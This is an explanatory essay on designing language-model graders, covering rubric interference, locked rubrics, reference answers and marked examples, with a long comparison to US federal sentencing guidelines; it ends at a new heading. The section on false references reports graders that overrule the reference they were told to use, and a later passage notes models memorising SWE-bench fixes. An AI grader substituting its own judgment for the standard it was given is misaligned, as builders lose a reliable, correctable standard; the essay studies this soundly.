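Checking all the criteria in one call takes less compute because the model reads the work only once. But the verdict on one criterion can shift depending on which others are in the call, an effect called rubric interference. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, four open-weight models graded HealthBench replies with up to ten criteria each, checking the criteria both together and separately. Qwen3-32B, the largest, gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of the criteria, but all the verdicts matched for only 36% of the replies. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 73.3% and 8%. Repeated runs under the same conditions agreed at least 98% of the time, so these differences weren't ordinary noise.

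In one example from another dataset, Qwen3-14B gave an answer three out of five for both comprehension and factual accuracy when it graded the two criteria separately. When it graded them together, it gave four for comprehension and two for accuracy. Changing the order of the criteria or adding irrelevant ones also changed the scores.

Grading each criterion separately keeps the criteria from interfering with one another, but it isn't always more accurate. Compared with joint grading, separate grading agreed with GPT-4.1's verdicts slightly more often for the two larger Qwen models and less often for the two smallest models. For Qwen3-8B, agreement was 72.9% with separate grading and 77.3% with joint grading. Seeing related criteria together may sometimes give a weak grader useful context. GPT-4.1 can also be wrong, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

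The human labels in RuVerBench are a better standard. Peng and colleagues tested six models on a fifth of the benchmark. On coding logs, all six became less accurate when they checked four or five criteria in one call, often by ten points or more. On research reports, the changes were small and went in both directions. Length is a likely reason for the difference, since the logs averaged about 49,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and the reports about 7,000.

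For long work, checking one criterion per call is safer. For short work, a builder can grade a test set both ways to see whether putting all the criteria in one call, which is cheaper, makes the grades worse. If the criteria do go into one call, their number and order should stay the same for every item.

### Locking the rubric and requiring evidence

Even with a fixed rubric, a grader interprets the wording afresh for each piece of work. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this variation in *RULERS*. Their system has a model convert the rubric into a detailed checklist once, then uses that checklist unchanged for all later grading. The grader gives each checklist item 0, 1 or 2 points and copies out passages from the work as evidence. Ordinary code checks whether the quotations appear in the work and converts the average into a score, which it caps if too few quotations are genuine.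 Finally, the system calibrates its scores, adjusting them to match the distribution of scores that people gave to similar work.

On a collection of student essays, RULERS with GPT-4o-mini reached a weighted kappa of 0.73 with human graders, compared with 0.43 for an ordinary prompt containing the rubric. Hong and colleagues then removed one part at a time:

| Version | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
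| Full system | 0.73 |
| Without the locked checklist | 0.70 |
| Without the evidence check | 0.69 |
| Without calibration | 0.26 |

Calibration mattered most in the other two collections as well. The locked checklist and the evidence check helped, but a builder who adopts only those two shouldn't expect the main reported result. Calibration requires a set of human-scored work, and it may need repeating when the rubric or the kind of work changes.

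The locked version was also much less sensitive to how the rubric was presented. Reversing the order of the criteria sharply reduced the ordinary prompt's agreement with human graders on the essays but barely affected RULERS. Locking also preserves a rubric's mistakes, so a builder still needs a way to issue corrected versions.

Requiring graders to quote the work they grade makes their decisions easier to audit, although a genuine quotation doesn't prove that the work meets the criterion. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that short excerpts are poor evidence for qualities such as the coherence of a whole essay. The code that checks quotations can also reject a valid one over a small formatting difference.

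### Rubrics and overall judgment

Nagl defends rubrics mainly because people can check them. Examination law requires graders to apply a stated standard and give reasons. With a rubric, a candidate can see the standard, find the criterion on which they lost points and challenge that decision. Nagl therefore recommends rubrics as the default for legal exams, even though another method may rank answers better.

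The case for overall judgment is that a list of criteria doesn't fully capture quality. An essay can meet every criterion but be so muddled that it is worse than one that misses two. In JudgmentBench, practising attorneys assessed answers to 30 legal tasks, with the answers written at three levels of quality. The attorneys' rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order when they compared answers in pairs, but only 0.15 when they scored answers with a rubric. GPT-5.4 also matched the attorneys' rankings better with pairs (0.38) than with the rubric (0.20).

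Salinas et al. (2026) chose pairwise comparison for a similar reason when they had law professors judge answers from language models. They argue that it has advantages over rubrics where quality is elusive. Each professor made about 150 to 200 comparisons. But a preference alone doesn't show why a professor preferred an answer, so Salinas et al. also had to measure features such as length, structure and confidence of tone to see how much of the preference style could explain.

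The JudgmentBench results are less damaging to rubrics than they appear. Its three quality levels came from prompting a model to write better or worse answers, so every aspect of quality rose and fell together. Real answers are often strong on one issue and weak on another, and a rubric can capture that. Nobody had checked its rubrics against graded answers, either. Pairwise comparison also can't produce a grade by itself, since the best of five bad answers is still bad. I would still take the result as a warning that a professional-looking rubric can be nearly useless for ranking, and that a builder should test it against experts' overall judgments before relying on it.

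*Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a rubric helps a model match a professor's grades. The model regraded 205 scripts from four final exams, in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations. Nagl reports that GPT-5's grades had correlations of 0.66 to 0.80 with the professors' grades when it had little guidance, and 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric. Asking for a separate score on each element of the rubric brought no further improvement, and neither did comparing scripts in pairs with the rubric at hand.

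More structure brought the machine's grades closer to the individual professor's, but that didn't necessarily make them better. In the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, Posner says that there is no objective grade and that most exams probably have a range of reasonable ones. A study from 1968 supports him: seventeen US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide, and the reliability of a single professor's grade was only 0.58. A rubric that precisely captures one professor's view will also capture that professor's quirks. The correlations also don't show whether the machine marked as harshly as the professors did.

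Posner also sees a drawback in detailed rubrics, which leave less room to reward students' creative or unexpected answers. Nagl suggests reserving a small share of the marks, perhaps a tenth, for qualities such as a sound solution that nobody foresaw, and having the grader give a written reason each time they award them. On a ten-point rubric, that single point can lift a borderline script, but it isn't enough for one whose whole approach is missing from the rubric. Nagl would have the grader flag such a script for the examiner to read.

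## What sentencing grids gained and cost in courts

Before 1987, US federal judges could choose almost any sentence within wide limits set by Congress, and defendants had little chance of changing it on appeal. In the early 1970s, researchers sent identical case files to 50 judges and asked each for a sentence. For one defendant, the answers ranged from three years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, note that the judges made different assumptions about parole, which may explain part of the gap.

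Results like these helped persuade Congress to pass the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. The act created the Sentencing Commission, whose binding guidelines, built around a grid, took effect in November 1987. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. Researchers can therefore compare judges before the grid, under a binding grid and under an advisory one.

### How the grid works

The judge does most of the work before looking at the table. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Introduction, Authority, and General Application Principles* (2025) lists the steps in a fixed order. The judge starts with a base level for the offence and changes it for details such as how badly the victim was hurt. The judge then adjusts it for the type of victim, the defendant's role and any obstruction of justice. Next, the judge combines multiple convictions into one level and adjusts that level if the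 defendant has accepted responsibility. Separately, the judge assigns points for the defendant's record, and these determine the criminal history category.

In the November 2025 table, offence level 20 in the lowest history category gives 33 to 41 months, and level 21 gives 37 to 46 months. These ranges overlap, so a judge who thinks 39 months is right can impose it at either level. Level 22 gives 41 to 51 months, which rules out 39. A defendant at level 20 with two history points instead of one moves into the next history category and faces 37 to 46 months, the same range as one extra offence level would give.

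An increase of six levels roughly doubles the sentence, so one level adds more time in serious cases. From level 30 to level 31, for example, the bottom of the range rises by 11 months. In most rubrics, by contrast, a criterion is worth the same number of points regardless of the quality of the rest of the work.

Congress also limited the width of each range. The top may exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever is greater (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2025). For a range that starts at 33 months, 25% is 8.25 months, so the upper limit is 41 months.

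The manual also has rules for overlapping provisions. If someone shoots a police officer during a robbery, the judge may have to add levels for both the injury and the victim's job, even though both increases come from one act. But when the manual lists injuries by severity, the judge applies only the entry that fits best. A rubric needs similar rules, or one grader will deduct points twice for the same mistake and another only once.

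### How much the binding grid helped

Anderson and colleagues were able to measure the differences between judges because many courts assign cases at random. Some clerks drew judges' names from a shuffled deck of cards or a spinning hopper. With enough cases, each judge in an office should get a similar mix, so lasting differences in their average sentences come from the judges.

The sample had 77,201 cases from 26 court offices, filed between July 1981 and December 1993. The researchers counted acquittals and dismissals as zero months, because the courts assign cases at random before anyone knows how they will end. Even equally strict judges would have slightly different average sentences by chance, so the researchers used a statistical model to separate chance from real differences.

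In 1986–87, the expected difference between two judges in the same office was about 17% of the average sentence, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93, it was about 11%, or 3.9 months. The gap shrank by about a third as a percentage but only a fifth in months, because the average sentence rose from 29 to 35 months.

The fall of six percentage points has a standard error of about two, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. How much of the fall the grid caused is less certain. Congress introduced mandatory minimum sentences for drug offences in 1986, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that these contributed substantially to the fall. Only about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 ended in a sentence under the guidelines. In their most cautious comparison, which followed the same judges from 1986–87 to 1989–90, the gap fell from about 17% to 13%, a change that could be due to chance.

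The figures also cover the sentences judges announced, which could differ from the time people served. Before the guidelines, parole officials used their own grid to decide when most prisoners were released, which may already have evened out some of the differences between judges. The act that led to the guidelines also abolished parole, so differences in time served may have shrunk less than differences in announced sentences.

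Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999), in *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity*, also found a modest improvement. The judge's identity accounted for 2.32% of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24% in 1994–95. These shares are small mainly because offences differ so much. A strict judge can still add several months to a defendant's sentence.

An earlier Commission study had a more basic problem. It grouped cases by the factors the guidelines treat as relevant, then found that sentences within each group had become more alike. Anderson and colleagues point out that this mostly confirmed that judges were following the guidelines. A builder can make the same mistake by judging a rubric only by whether graders' scores follow it.

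### What happened when the grid became advisory

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because they required longer sentences based on facts found by judges rather than juries. The Court made the guidelines advisory. In 2007, it told appeals courts to defer more to judges who sentenced outside the guideline range (*Gall*) and allowed judges to do so because they disagreed with the Commission's policy (*Kimbrough*).

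*Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime* (Yang, 2014) linked almost 400,000 defendants to their judges and found that differences between judges doubled after *Booker*. In Yang's 2013 draft of the article, a judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a sentence before *Booker* and 5.3 months after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*.

Yang measures the distance from the average judge, while Anderson and colleagues measure the distance between two judges. If judges' severity follows a bell curve, 5.3 months on Yang's measure corresponds to about six months on theirs. That is more than the 4.9 months Anderson and colleagues found before the guidelines, but the samples and methods differ, and a gap in months tends to grow when sentences get longer. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the advisory grid did no good.

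Judges appointed after *Booker* seemed less attached to the guidelines than judges who had worked under them when they were mandatory. Habit may therefore have kept some of the earlier judges close to the grid after they no longer had to follow it.

Later studies by the U.S. Sentencing Commission also found growing differences in sentencing. *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) compared judges in 30 cities with the average for their own city and found that differences had grown since *Booker*, though more slowly after 2011. The spread had widened in 25 of the 30 cities, according to VICE News' *Federal judges are giving out shorter sentences in 30 cities*. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2020) found that differences between court districts were growing too.

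The evidence on race is less clear. Yang (2015), in *Free at Last*, found that after *Booker* black defendants' sentences grew about two months longer relative to those of comparable white defendants. Starr and Rehavi, in the *Yale Law Journal*, followed cases from arrest to sentence and found no evidence that racial disparity had increased. They argue that earlier studies failed to separate the effect of *Booker* from other trends.

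### The rules in force now

Since November 2025, sentencing has had two steps. The judge must first calculate the guideline range correctly. The judge then considers the factors in the sentencing statute, including the defendant's history and the need to avoid unwarranted disparities, and chooses a sentence that is "sufficient, but not greater than necessary".

In between, judges used to consider "departures", which were reasons the manual itself gave for leaving the range. After *Booker*, judges increasingly used "variances" instead, which rest on the broader factors in the statute. The Commission therefore removed departures from the manual. It intended the change to be "outcome neutral", since judges can still rely on the same facts for a variance.

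The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) is also shortening the manual. It reviewed how often judges used each of the 298 specific offence characteristics, the details that change an offence's base level, and is deleting 26 of them from November 2026 because they rarely apply. The builder of a long rubric could do the same review with a log of past gradings, though a rarely used criterion may still be worth keeping if it catches a serious fault.

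### Unlike cases in the same cell

Two defendants with the same offence level and criminal history can differ in ways many people would consider important. One might be raising three children alone, while the other has no dependants. Congress told the Commission that family ties, education and employment record are generally inappropriate grounds for recommending prison or a longer term, so both defendants normally get the same range. When the grid was binding, a judge had little room to treat them differently.

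Anderson and colleagues distinguish this problem from disparity, which they define as variation due to who decides the case. If every judge gave both defendants 36 months, there would be no disparity, but the sentences could still be unjust. The 17% and 11% figures don't measure such injustice, much as a grader's kappa doesn't measure whether a criterion is bad.

A defender of the grid can reply that people disagree about what should affect a sentence. Whether a parent deserves a shorter one depends on the purpose of punishment, but almost everyone agrees that it shouldn't depend on which judge happens to get the case. Anderson and colleagues add that a sentence is supposed to express the community's judgment of a crime, and that it looks more like one person's opinion if judges give widely different sentences for the same crime.

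The binding grid also had exceptions. By the mid-1990s, judges went below the range in nearly 20% of cases because the defendant had helped to prosecute someone else, and outside it in another 10% to 12% because the case was unusual. The grid was therefore less rigid than it appears in the table, but judges could make the first kind of exception only if the prosecutor requested it.

Most judges wanted more freedom than mandatory guidelines allowed. In a 1996 survey, 73% of district judges said that mandatory guidelines were unnecessary. In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75% thought the advisory system best served the purposes of sentencing, and 3% preferred the mandatory one. Judges know the work well, but they also had a stake in the question because mandatory guidelines limited their own power.

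### From judges to prosecutors

Limiting judges' choices gave more influence to the people who act earlier in a case. One prosecutor may choose a charge that carries a mandatory ten years, while another might charge the same conduct in a way that leads to five. Probation officers investigate the facts and advise the judge on how the guidelines apply. In a drug case, even the undercover agent can influence the sentence, because it depends on the quantity of drugs and the agent often decides how much to buy or sell.

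These people also differed in their practices before the guidelines, but a judge with wide discretion could compensate for an unusually harsh charge. Under the binding grid, differences between prosecutors could directly affect the sentence. In 1994, judges in eastern Pennsylvania reduced the sentence in 49.3% of cases because the defendant had helped the prosecution. In Connecticut, where a committee that included the chief prosecutor had to approve each request for a reduction, the figure was 8.5%. The two districts may have had different kinds of cases, but a gap this large suggests that local policy mattered.

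Stith and José Cabranes had already criticized the guidelines more broadly in their book *Fear of Judging* (1998). It covers judges' complaints that the rules were as arbitrary as the discretion they replaced, and too complicated for defendants, victims and the public to follow.

Supporters of tighter guidelines can reply that giving power back to judges doesn't take it away from prosecutors. Yang found evidence that after *Booker*, prosecutors applied mandatory minimums selectively, depending on which judge had the case. Those minimums come from statutes and bind the judge whether or not the grid does. This weakens the case for blaming the grid alone and for making it binding again, since prosecutors would still choose the charge.

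Defenders and critics also disagree about whether the spread in sentences after *Booker* was bad. Some former officials wanted to give the guidelines more force again. Law360 quotes the opposing view that the disparity mostly came from judges trying to be more lenient than overly severe guidelines. If the grid is too harsh, a defendant before a lenient judge gets a fairer sentence, even though the judges as a group become less consistent.

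### How far a rubric resembles the grid

| | Sentencing grid | Scoring rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Set in advance | Levels for the offence and the defendant's record | Criteria and their weights |
| Open to inspection | Each adjustment | The verdict on each criterion |
| Left to judgment | The facts, and the choice within or outside the range | Whether the work meets each criterion |
| Usual result | A range of months | A single score |

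A defendant can dispute a particular adjustment in the grid, just as an exam candidate can dispute a criterion in a rubric. This becomes harder as the list of adjustments or criteria grows, which is a good reason to remove rarely used ones.

Sentencing grids and grading rubrics can also narrow the spread between decisions without eliminating it. The grid's measured gain was modest, and in the German exam study described earlier, a grading scheme roughly halved the spread between human markers. A grid gives a range, which makes clear that some judgment remains, while a rubric usually gives one number, which can make a borderline verdict look more certain than it is.

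The shift to prosecutors has a close equivalent in model grading. Suppose the shop's software drops the jacket customer's first message and starts the record with a reminder sent on day 32. The rubric counts the days up to the first message in the record, so every grader would wrongly fail the agent for granting the refund. As with a faulty rubric, rerunning the grader or changing the model wouldn't reveal the problem.

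Anderson and colleagues define total disparity as the variation that would appear if every possible combination of officials handled the same offender. Someone building a model grader can apply the same idea by having two people or programs independently prepare the record before grading. If the scores differ, the cause may be the preparation rather than the rubric.

*Booker* also shows that it matters whether a standard is binding. The table stayed in place, but judges' sentences varied more once they could depart from it more freely. A prompt that tells a model to use the rubric "as a guide" resembles the advisory grid. Code that adds up the points is closer to a binding one, although the model still decides which criteria the work meets. If a builder allows exceptions, the grader should record a reason for each, so the builder can see how often they occur and whether different models use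 them differently. The doubling among judges doesn't predict how large the effect would be for models.

Sentencing differs from model grading most clearly over rights. A sentence takes away a person's freedom, so the defendant can contest the facts before the judge and appeal, although *Gall* restricts what an appeals court can overturn. Under *Irizarry* (2008), the rule requiring advance notice of a departure also doesn't apply to a variance. Grading a chatbot's answer in a benchmark requires no hearing, and its developer can regrade thousands of answers after correcting a rubric, while nobody can give a prisoner back extra months already served.

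A builder can therefore accept a rigid rubric for a benchmark more readily than a court can accept a rigid sentencing grid. Grading student exams is more like sentencing, because someone can lose a qualification over a wrong grade.

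## Giving the grader a reference answer

A reference answer covers only one question, unlike a rubric or a sentencing grid, but it makes answers to that question easier to grade. The grader only has to check whether an answer matches the accepted one, rather than work out whether the answer is right.

The method is almost as old as model graders. MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations from 2023, gives its grader reference answers for the maths and reasoning questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends references mainly for factual tasks where the grader's own knowledge may be unreliable.

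### How much a reference helps

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of giving graders a reference answer, using 1,000 questions with checkable answers such as numbers, algebraic expressions and multiple-choice letters. Each question came with one correct and one incorrect response, so random guessing would score 50%. The graders labelled every response twice, once with the reference in the prompt and once without it.

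| Grader | With a reference | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.2% | 44.5% |

The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was more accurate with a reference answer than the 235-billion-parameter one was without it. The smallest Llama model did worse than guessing either way, so a grader still needs to be capable enough to compare two answers.

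In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at where the gain comes from. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers. Human experts then marked six models' responses to these questions and to 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Five of the six models graded the same responses with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human-written one.

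The human-written reference brought every grader closer to the experts. Without it, graders agreed well with the experts only on questions they had answered correctly themselves. In one test, GPT-4o had to pick the correct response from a pair with one correct and one wrong. When it used its own answer as the reference, its kappa with the experts was only 0.16 on questions it couldn't answer. Newer models can answer more of these questions, so they probably need a reference for fewer of them.

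### Accuracy and consistency

A reference answer does less to make a grader consistent with itself. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) had two models score open-ended answers from one to five. The full prompt contained scoring criteria written for the task and a reference answer that deserved a five, and the researchers also tested prompts without the criteria, the reference or both. They sampled five scores for each answer, compared the average with human scores and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistent the five scores were.

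| Prompt | GPT-4o: correlation with people | GPT-4o: alpha | Llama 3.1 70B: correlation with people | Llama 3.1 70B: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference | 0.666 | 0.908 | 0.641 | 0.806 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.921 | 0.581 | 0.824 |
| Reference only | 0.591 | 0.909 | 0.555 | 0.807 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.896 | 0.346 | 0.758 |

The criteria mattered more than the reference, and each partly made up for the lack of the other. Removing the reference lowered GPT-4o's correlation by 0.028 when the criteria were present and by 0.104 when they weren't. For Llama, the drops were 0.060 and 0.209. Adding a reference therefore helps less when the grader already has a good question-specific rubric than when the rubric is vague or missing.

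Alpha rose slightly when only the reference was removed, so the reference made these graders more accurate but not more consistent. The one clear exception was GPT-4o when it had to give a score immediately on a second benchmark, which includes answers designed to exploit graders' biases. Its alpha fell from 0.855 to 0.647 without the reference, but stayed at about 0.87 when it reasoned first.

In the same experiments, describing only the lowest and highest scores in the grading prompt worked about as well as describing all five. The average of five sampled GPT-4o scores correlated better with human judgments (0.666) than a single score with random sampling turned off (0.635).

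References can also make different models agree more often. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, had 11 open-weight models choose the better of two responses to an instruction, with GPT-4o writing most of the references. With references, average agreement between pairs of graders rose from 76.6% to 81.4%. Some of this rise comes from better accuracy, since two graders that both choose correctly must agree.

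The prompt's instructions for using the reference make a large difference. With an existing prompt that included a reference but gave little guidance on using it, the grader matched human choices 74.0% of the time. Shi and colleagues' prompt without a reference did about as well, at 73.7%. Their prompt with a reference, which told the grader to check facts against it and compare how well each response achieved what the reference did, reached 79.1%. A prompt that simply asked which response was more similar to the reference reached 77.7%.

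Weaker graders gained the most from a reference answer. Llama 3 8B improved from 72.3% to 77.5%, while Llama 3.1 70B improved only from 85.6% to 85.9%. Qwen 2.5 14B got slightly worse.

### Who should write it

Reference answers written by experts are expensive. Each question and answer in Krumdick and colleagues' finance set took about an hour to write, clean up and verify. By contrast, Shi and colleagues paid about $40 for DeepSeek-V3 to write 60,000 references for a training experiment.

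The cheap references may be wrong, though. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 maths and reasoning references in MT-Bench, which GPT-4 had written, and found faults in 15 of them. Some had the wrong final answer, and others reached the right one by invalid reasoning. To find out how much the source of a reference matters, they then compared several kinds on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly:

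| Reference shown to the grader | Kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified as correct | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Written by a person, then altered to be wrong | 0.21 |

The margins of error are 0.06 to 0.08, so the human-written references may not be better than the verified GPT-4o references. Compared with using no reference, the verified ones gave about two-thirds of the improvement that the human-written ones did. For most builders, the sensible compromise is to have a model draft the references and an expert check them.

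Letting the grader use its own unchecked reference is risky on hard questions. If the grader misunderstands the question, its reference will probably be wrong, and a response with the same mistake will match it. Who writes the reference seems to matter less on ordinary chatbot instructions. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, graders given the same prompt scored 73.3% with their own references and 74.0% with GPT-4o's.

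### What to put in it

A reference can contain just the final answer or the whole solution. In one of the finance questions, a company leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year of the lease. The total is $21,000, or $10,500 a year. The company used the telephones for nine months of 2023, so its expense for 2023 is $7,875. It had paid only $3,000 by the end of December, so it must record the other $4,875 as owed.

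A grader given only the last two figures can check a response's result but has no reference for the reasoning behind it. The experts marked a response wrong if any part of it was wrong, so their references include every step. If only the result matters, a short reference is safer because it gives the grader fewer irrelevant details to compare.

Giving the grader several references helps when a correct answer can take a few known forms. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) gave the grader a reference in the language requested for the response, an English version and a list of alternative English names. It also instructed the grader not to penalise a response for using another language if the central fact was correct.

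Nobody can list every acceptable form of a refund reply or a legal opinion, so the builder has to decide whether the grader may accept a valid answer that takes a different approach from the reference. For a calculation with one correct result, the grader can ignore the approach and check the result. In an open-ended task, the grader has to judge whether the other approach is valid, which is the kind of judgment the reference was supposed to make unnecessary. A strong grader may be able to make that judgment, but with a weak one it is probably better to require a match and have a person review the answers that fail.

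### When the reference contradicts the grader

A reference can act as a standard only if the grader follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct references with false ones. They took about 3,450 questions from four factual question sets and gave each one a true reference and a false one. GPT-4o then wrote a short answer to match each reference.

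One question, for example, asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The true reference is "Shere Khan" and the false one is "Bing Russell". The grader was instructed to mark answers against the reference it received, so when given the false reference, it should accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan".

Some of the false references were random answers of the same type from the same collection, such as another person's name. Others were plausible wrong answers written by GPT-5. Lee and colleagues kept only false references that conflicted with the graders' knowledge, and checked the items by hand.

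They tested 13 models at temperature zero with a widely used grading prompt from OpenAI. Most models had the largest drops on the science questions with random false references:

| Grader | Accuracy with the true reference | Accuracy with the false reference | Accepted the matching false answer | Rejected the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
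| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |

The last two columns apply to the false reference. A grader that followed its instructions perfectly would score 100% in both columns, while one that relied entirely on its own knowledge would score close to zero.

Most models fell in between. GPT-4o rejected most answers of both kinds, as if it required an answer to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge. The Qwen model accepted most answers of both kinds, as if matching either one were enough. Llama often made both mistakes.

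Plausible false references caused smaller drops than random ones. On the science questions, GPT-4o lost 22.0 percentage points with plausible false references and 48.7 with random ones. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any collection with either kind.

Lee and colleagues then checked whether the graders were unable to compare an answer with a reference. They took questions that a grader had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the false reference. The drop almost disappeared, so the graders could compare answers well enough when the reference agreed with what they had learned in training. Drops were larger when the false reference named a famous person or when the question concerned a fact that never changes, and small for facts that change quickly.

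Using a larger model didn't reliably help. On one collection, Qwen 2.5 32B lost 30.4 points when given random false references, while the 7B version lost 23.7.

Changes to the prompt helped only partly. Telling GPT-4o to base its verdict only on the reference reduced its drop on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Adding worked examples of false references made almost no difference. Asking it to reason first increased the drop to 66.2 points, although reasoning helped with plausible false references.

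Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the grader used outside knowledge in its written reasoning to overrule the reference. In the Mowgli example, GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect, named Shere Khan as the right answer and failed the response that matched the reference.

These results cover short factual questions, and many of the false references are absurd. Real references are rarely so far off, and GPT-5's results suggest that the problem may be much smaller in newer models. A builder can test a grader by altering 50 references and counting how many verdicts change as they should.

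### Whether the grader should obey

Ignoring the reference is clearly a fault when the builder knows something the model doesn't. Suppose the shop extends its refund period from 30 to 45 days and updates its references. A grader that still fails answers granting refunds on day 40, because 30 days is the usual period, is applying the shop's old policy. An exam question that asks students to assume an invented law would cause the same problem.

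Departing from the reference can also protect a correct answer when the reference is wrong. More than a third of MT-Bench's maths and reasoning references were faulty, so a grader that always followed them would have failed some good responses.

But this protection is unreliable. In Krumdick and colleagues' comparison, kappa was 0.21 with the altered references and 0.46 with no reference, so the graders must often have followed the altered ones. Krumdick and colleagues' questions mostly involved specialist knowledge or several steps of calculation, while Lee and colleagues asked for single facts. Graders thus seem most likely to overrule a wrong reference on well-known facts, where a human reviewer would also notice the mistake, and more likely to follow it on hard questions, where mistakes are difficult to spot. This reading is tentative because the two experiments used different tasks and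 partly different models.

Overruling the reference answer also makes grading less consistent between models. Different models have learned different facts, so two graders with the same reference may overrule it on different questions.

It is better to have the grader mark the work against the reference and separately report any reference it judges to be wrong. An expert can then check the reported references and correct any errors for all later grading. This uses the grader's knowledge without letting it change the standard for individual responses. It still depends on the grader marking against the reference as instructed, which GPT-4o often failed to do. Lee and colleagues suggest training graders on examples in which the correct verdict contradicts what the model has learned.

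### Valid answers that don't match

A grader given a correct reference can still reject correct answers that are written differently. Yan and colleagues found that graders often failed responses that listed the right values in a different order, or that gave an algebraic expression equivalent to the reference but not simplified. GPT-4o's accuracy was 94.8% on numerical answers overall, 87.1% on those with several values, and 78.1% on equations.

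Ordinary code can check some kinds of equivalence, but a standard program for comparing mathematical answers scored 75.6% on expressions, while GPT-4o scored 90.2%. A builder can also state in the prompt that order doesn't matter and that equivalent forms count as correct.

Graders also accept wrong answers. Yan and colleagues built a harder test from 1,000 responses on which five strong models had split three to two. Of these, 709 were wrong, partly because larger models tended to accept incorrect answers. The best graders scored 87.9%. GPT-4o scored 72.6%, barely more than the 70.9% it would have got by rejecting everything. Relaxing the match to accept more valid answers could therefore let more wrong ones through.

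Instructions can make a grader apply a reference too strictly. Shi and colleagues' most accurate prompt discourages content that goes beyond the reference. That suits a test in which people prefer short answers. In the shop, it could lead the grader to mark down an agent who approves the refund and also mentions that the customer can exchange the jacket for another size.

Software benchmarks, which use tests instead of a written reference, have a similar problem. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a bug in a real program and writes a fix, which automatic tests then check. If the tests require a detail that isn't in the description, they reject fixes that solve the problem another way.

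OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems in February 2026 and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The 138 problems made up 27.6% of the benchmark, and OpenAI had picked them because models often failed them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the benchmark as a whole. If none of the other problems were flawed, the overall share would be about 16%.

OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This could make the flawed tests even more misleading, because a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the details the tests check for, while one that finds its own solution may fail.

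If several strong models fail the same question, either the question is hard or the reference answer is too narrow. An expert who reads those failed answers first will find more bad references than one who checks the same number of answers at random.

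## Choosing scored examples to put in the prompt

Examination boards use marked examples as well as a written mark scheme to align their markers. In England, the regulator required boards to standardise the marking of GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at about 16. According to *Tools for the trade*, the methods included meetings and example scripts that the principal examiner had marked. *Online standardisation* describes a version in which examiners first read some papers alongside a provisional mark scheme. They then mark practice scripts and can look up the definitive mark, the reason for it and notes on where the candidate earned each point. Finally, they mark a test batch, and the results help decide whether they can start on real scripts.

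Scored examples show where one score ends and the next begins, which a rubric often leaves unclear. The Thai bar exam's grading regulation, for example, didn't cover missing citations. An essay with missing citations, shown with its accepted mark, would have told every grader how the Bar Council wanted the omission marked. A reference answer couldn't have done this, because it shows only what full marks look like.

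The evidence that marked scripts help human examiners is weak. In *What makes marking reliable?*, Baird, Greatorex and Bell (2010) gave all examiners a mark scheme and gave some of them example scripts and feedback on how they marked those scripts. In a second experiment, all examiners had the scripts but some did not attend the coordination meeting. Neither the scripts nor the meeting improved reliability. *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking?* cites similar doubts about meetings for experienced examiners. A review, *Standardisation methods, mark schemes and their impact on marking reliability* (2014), calls the evidence on which features of marker training help "neither coherent nor strong".

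Experienced examiners may already know the standard from earlier years, in which case the scripts would add little. A model grader has no such experience of a particular board or shop, so it could still benefit from them.

### How much examples help a model grader

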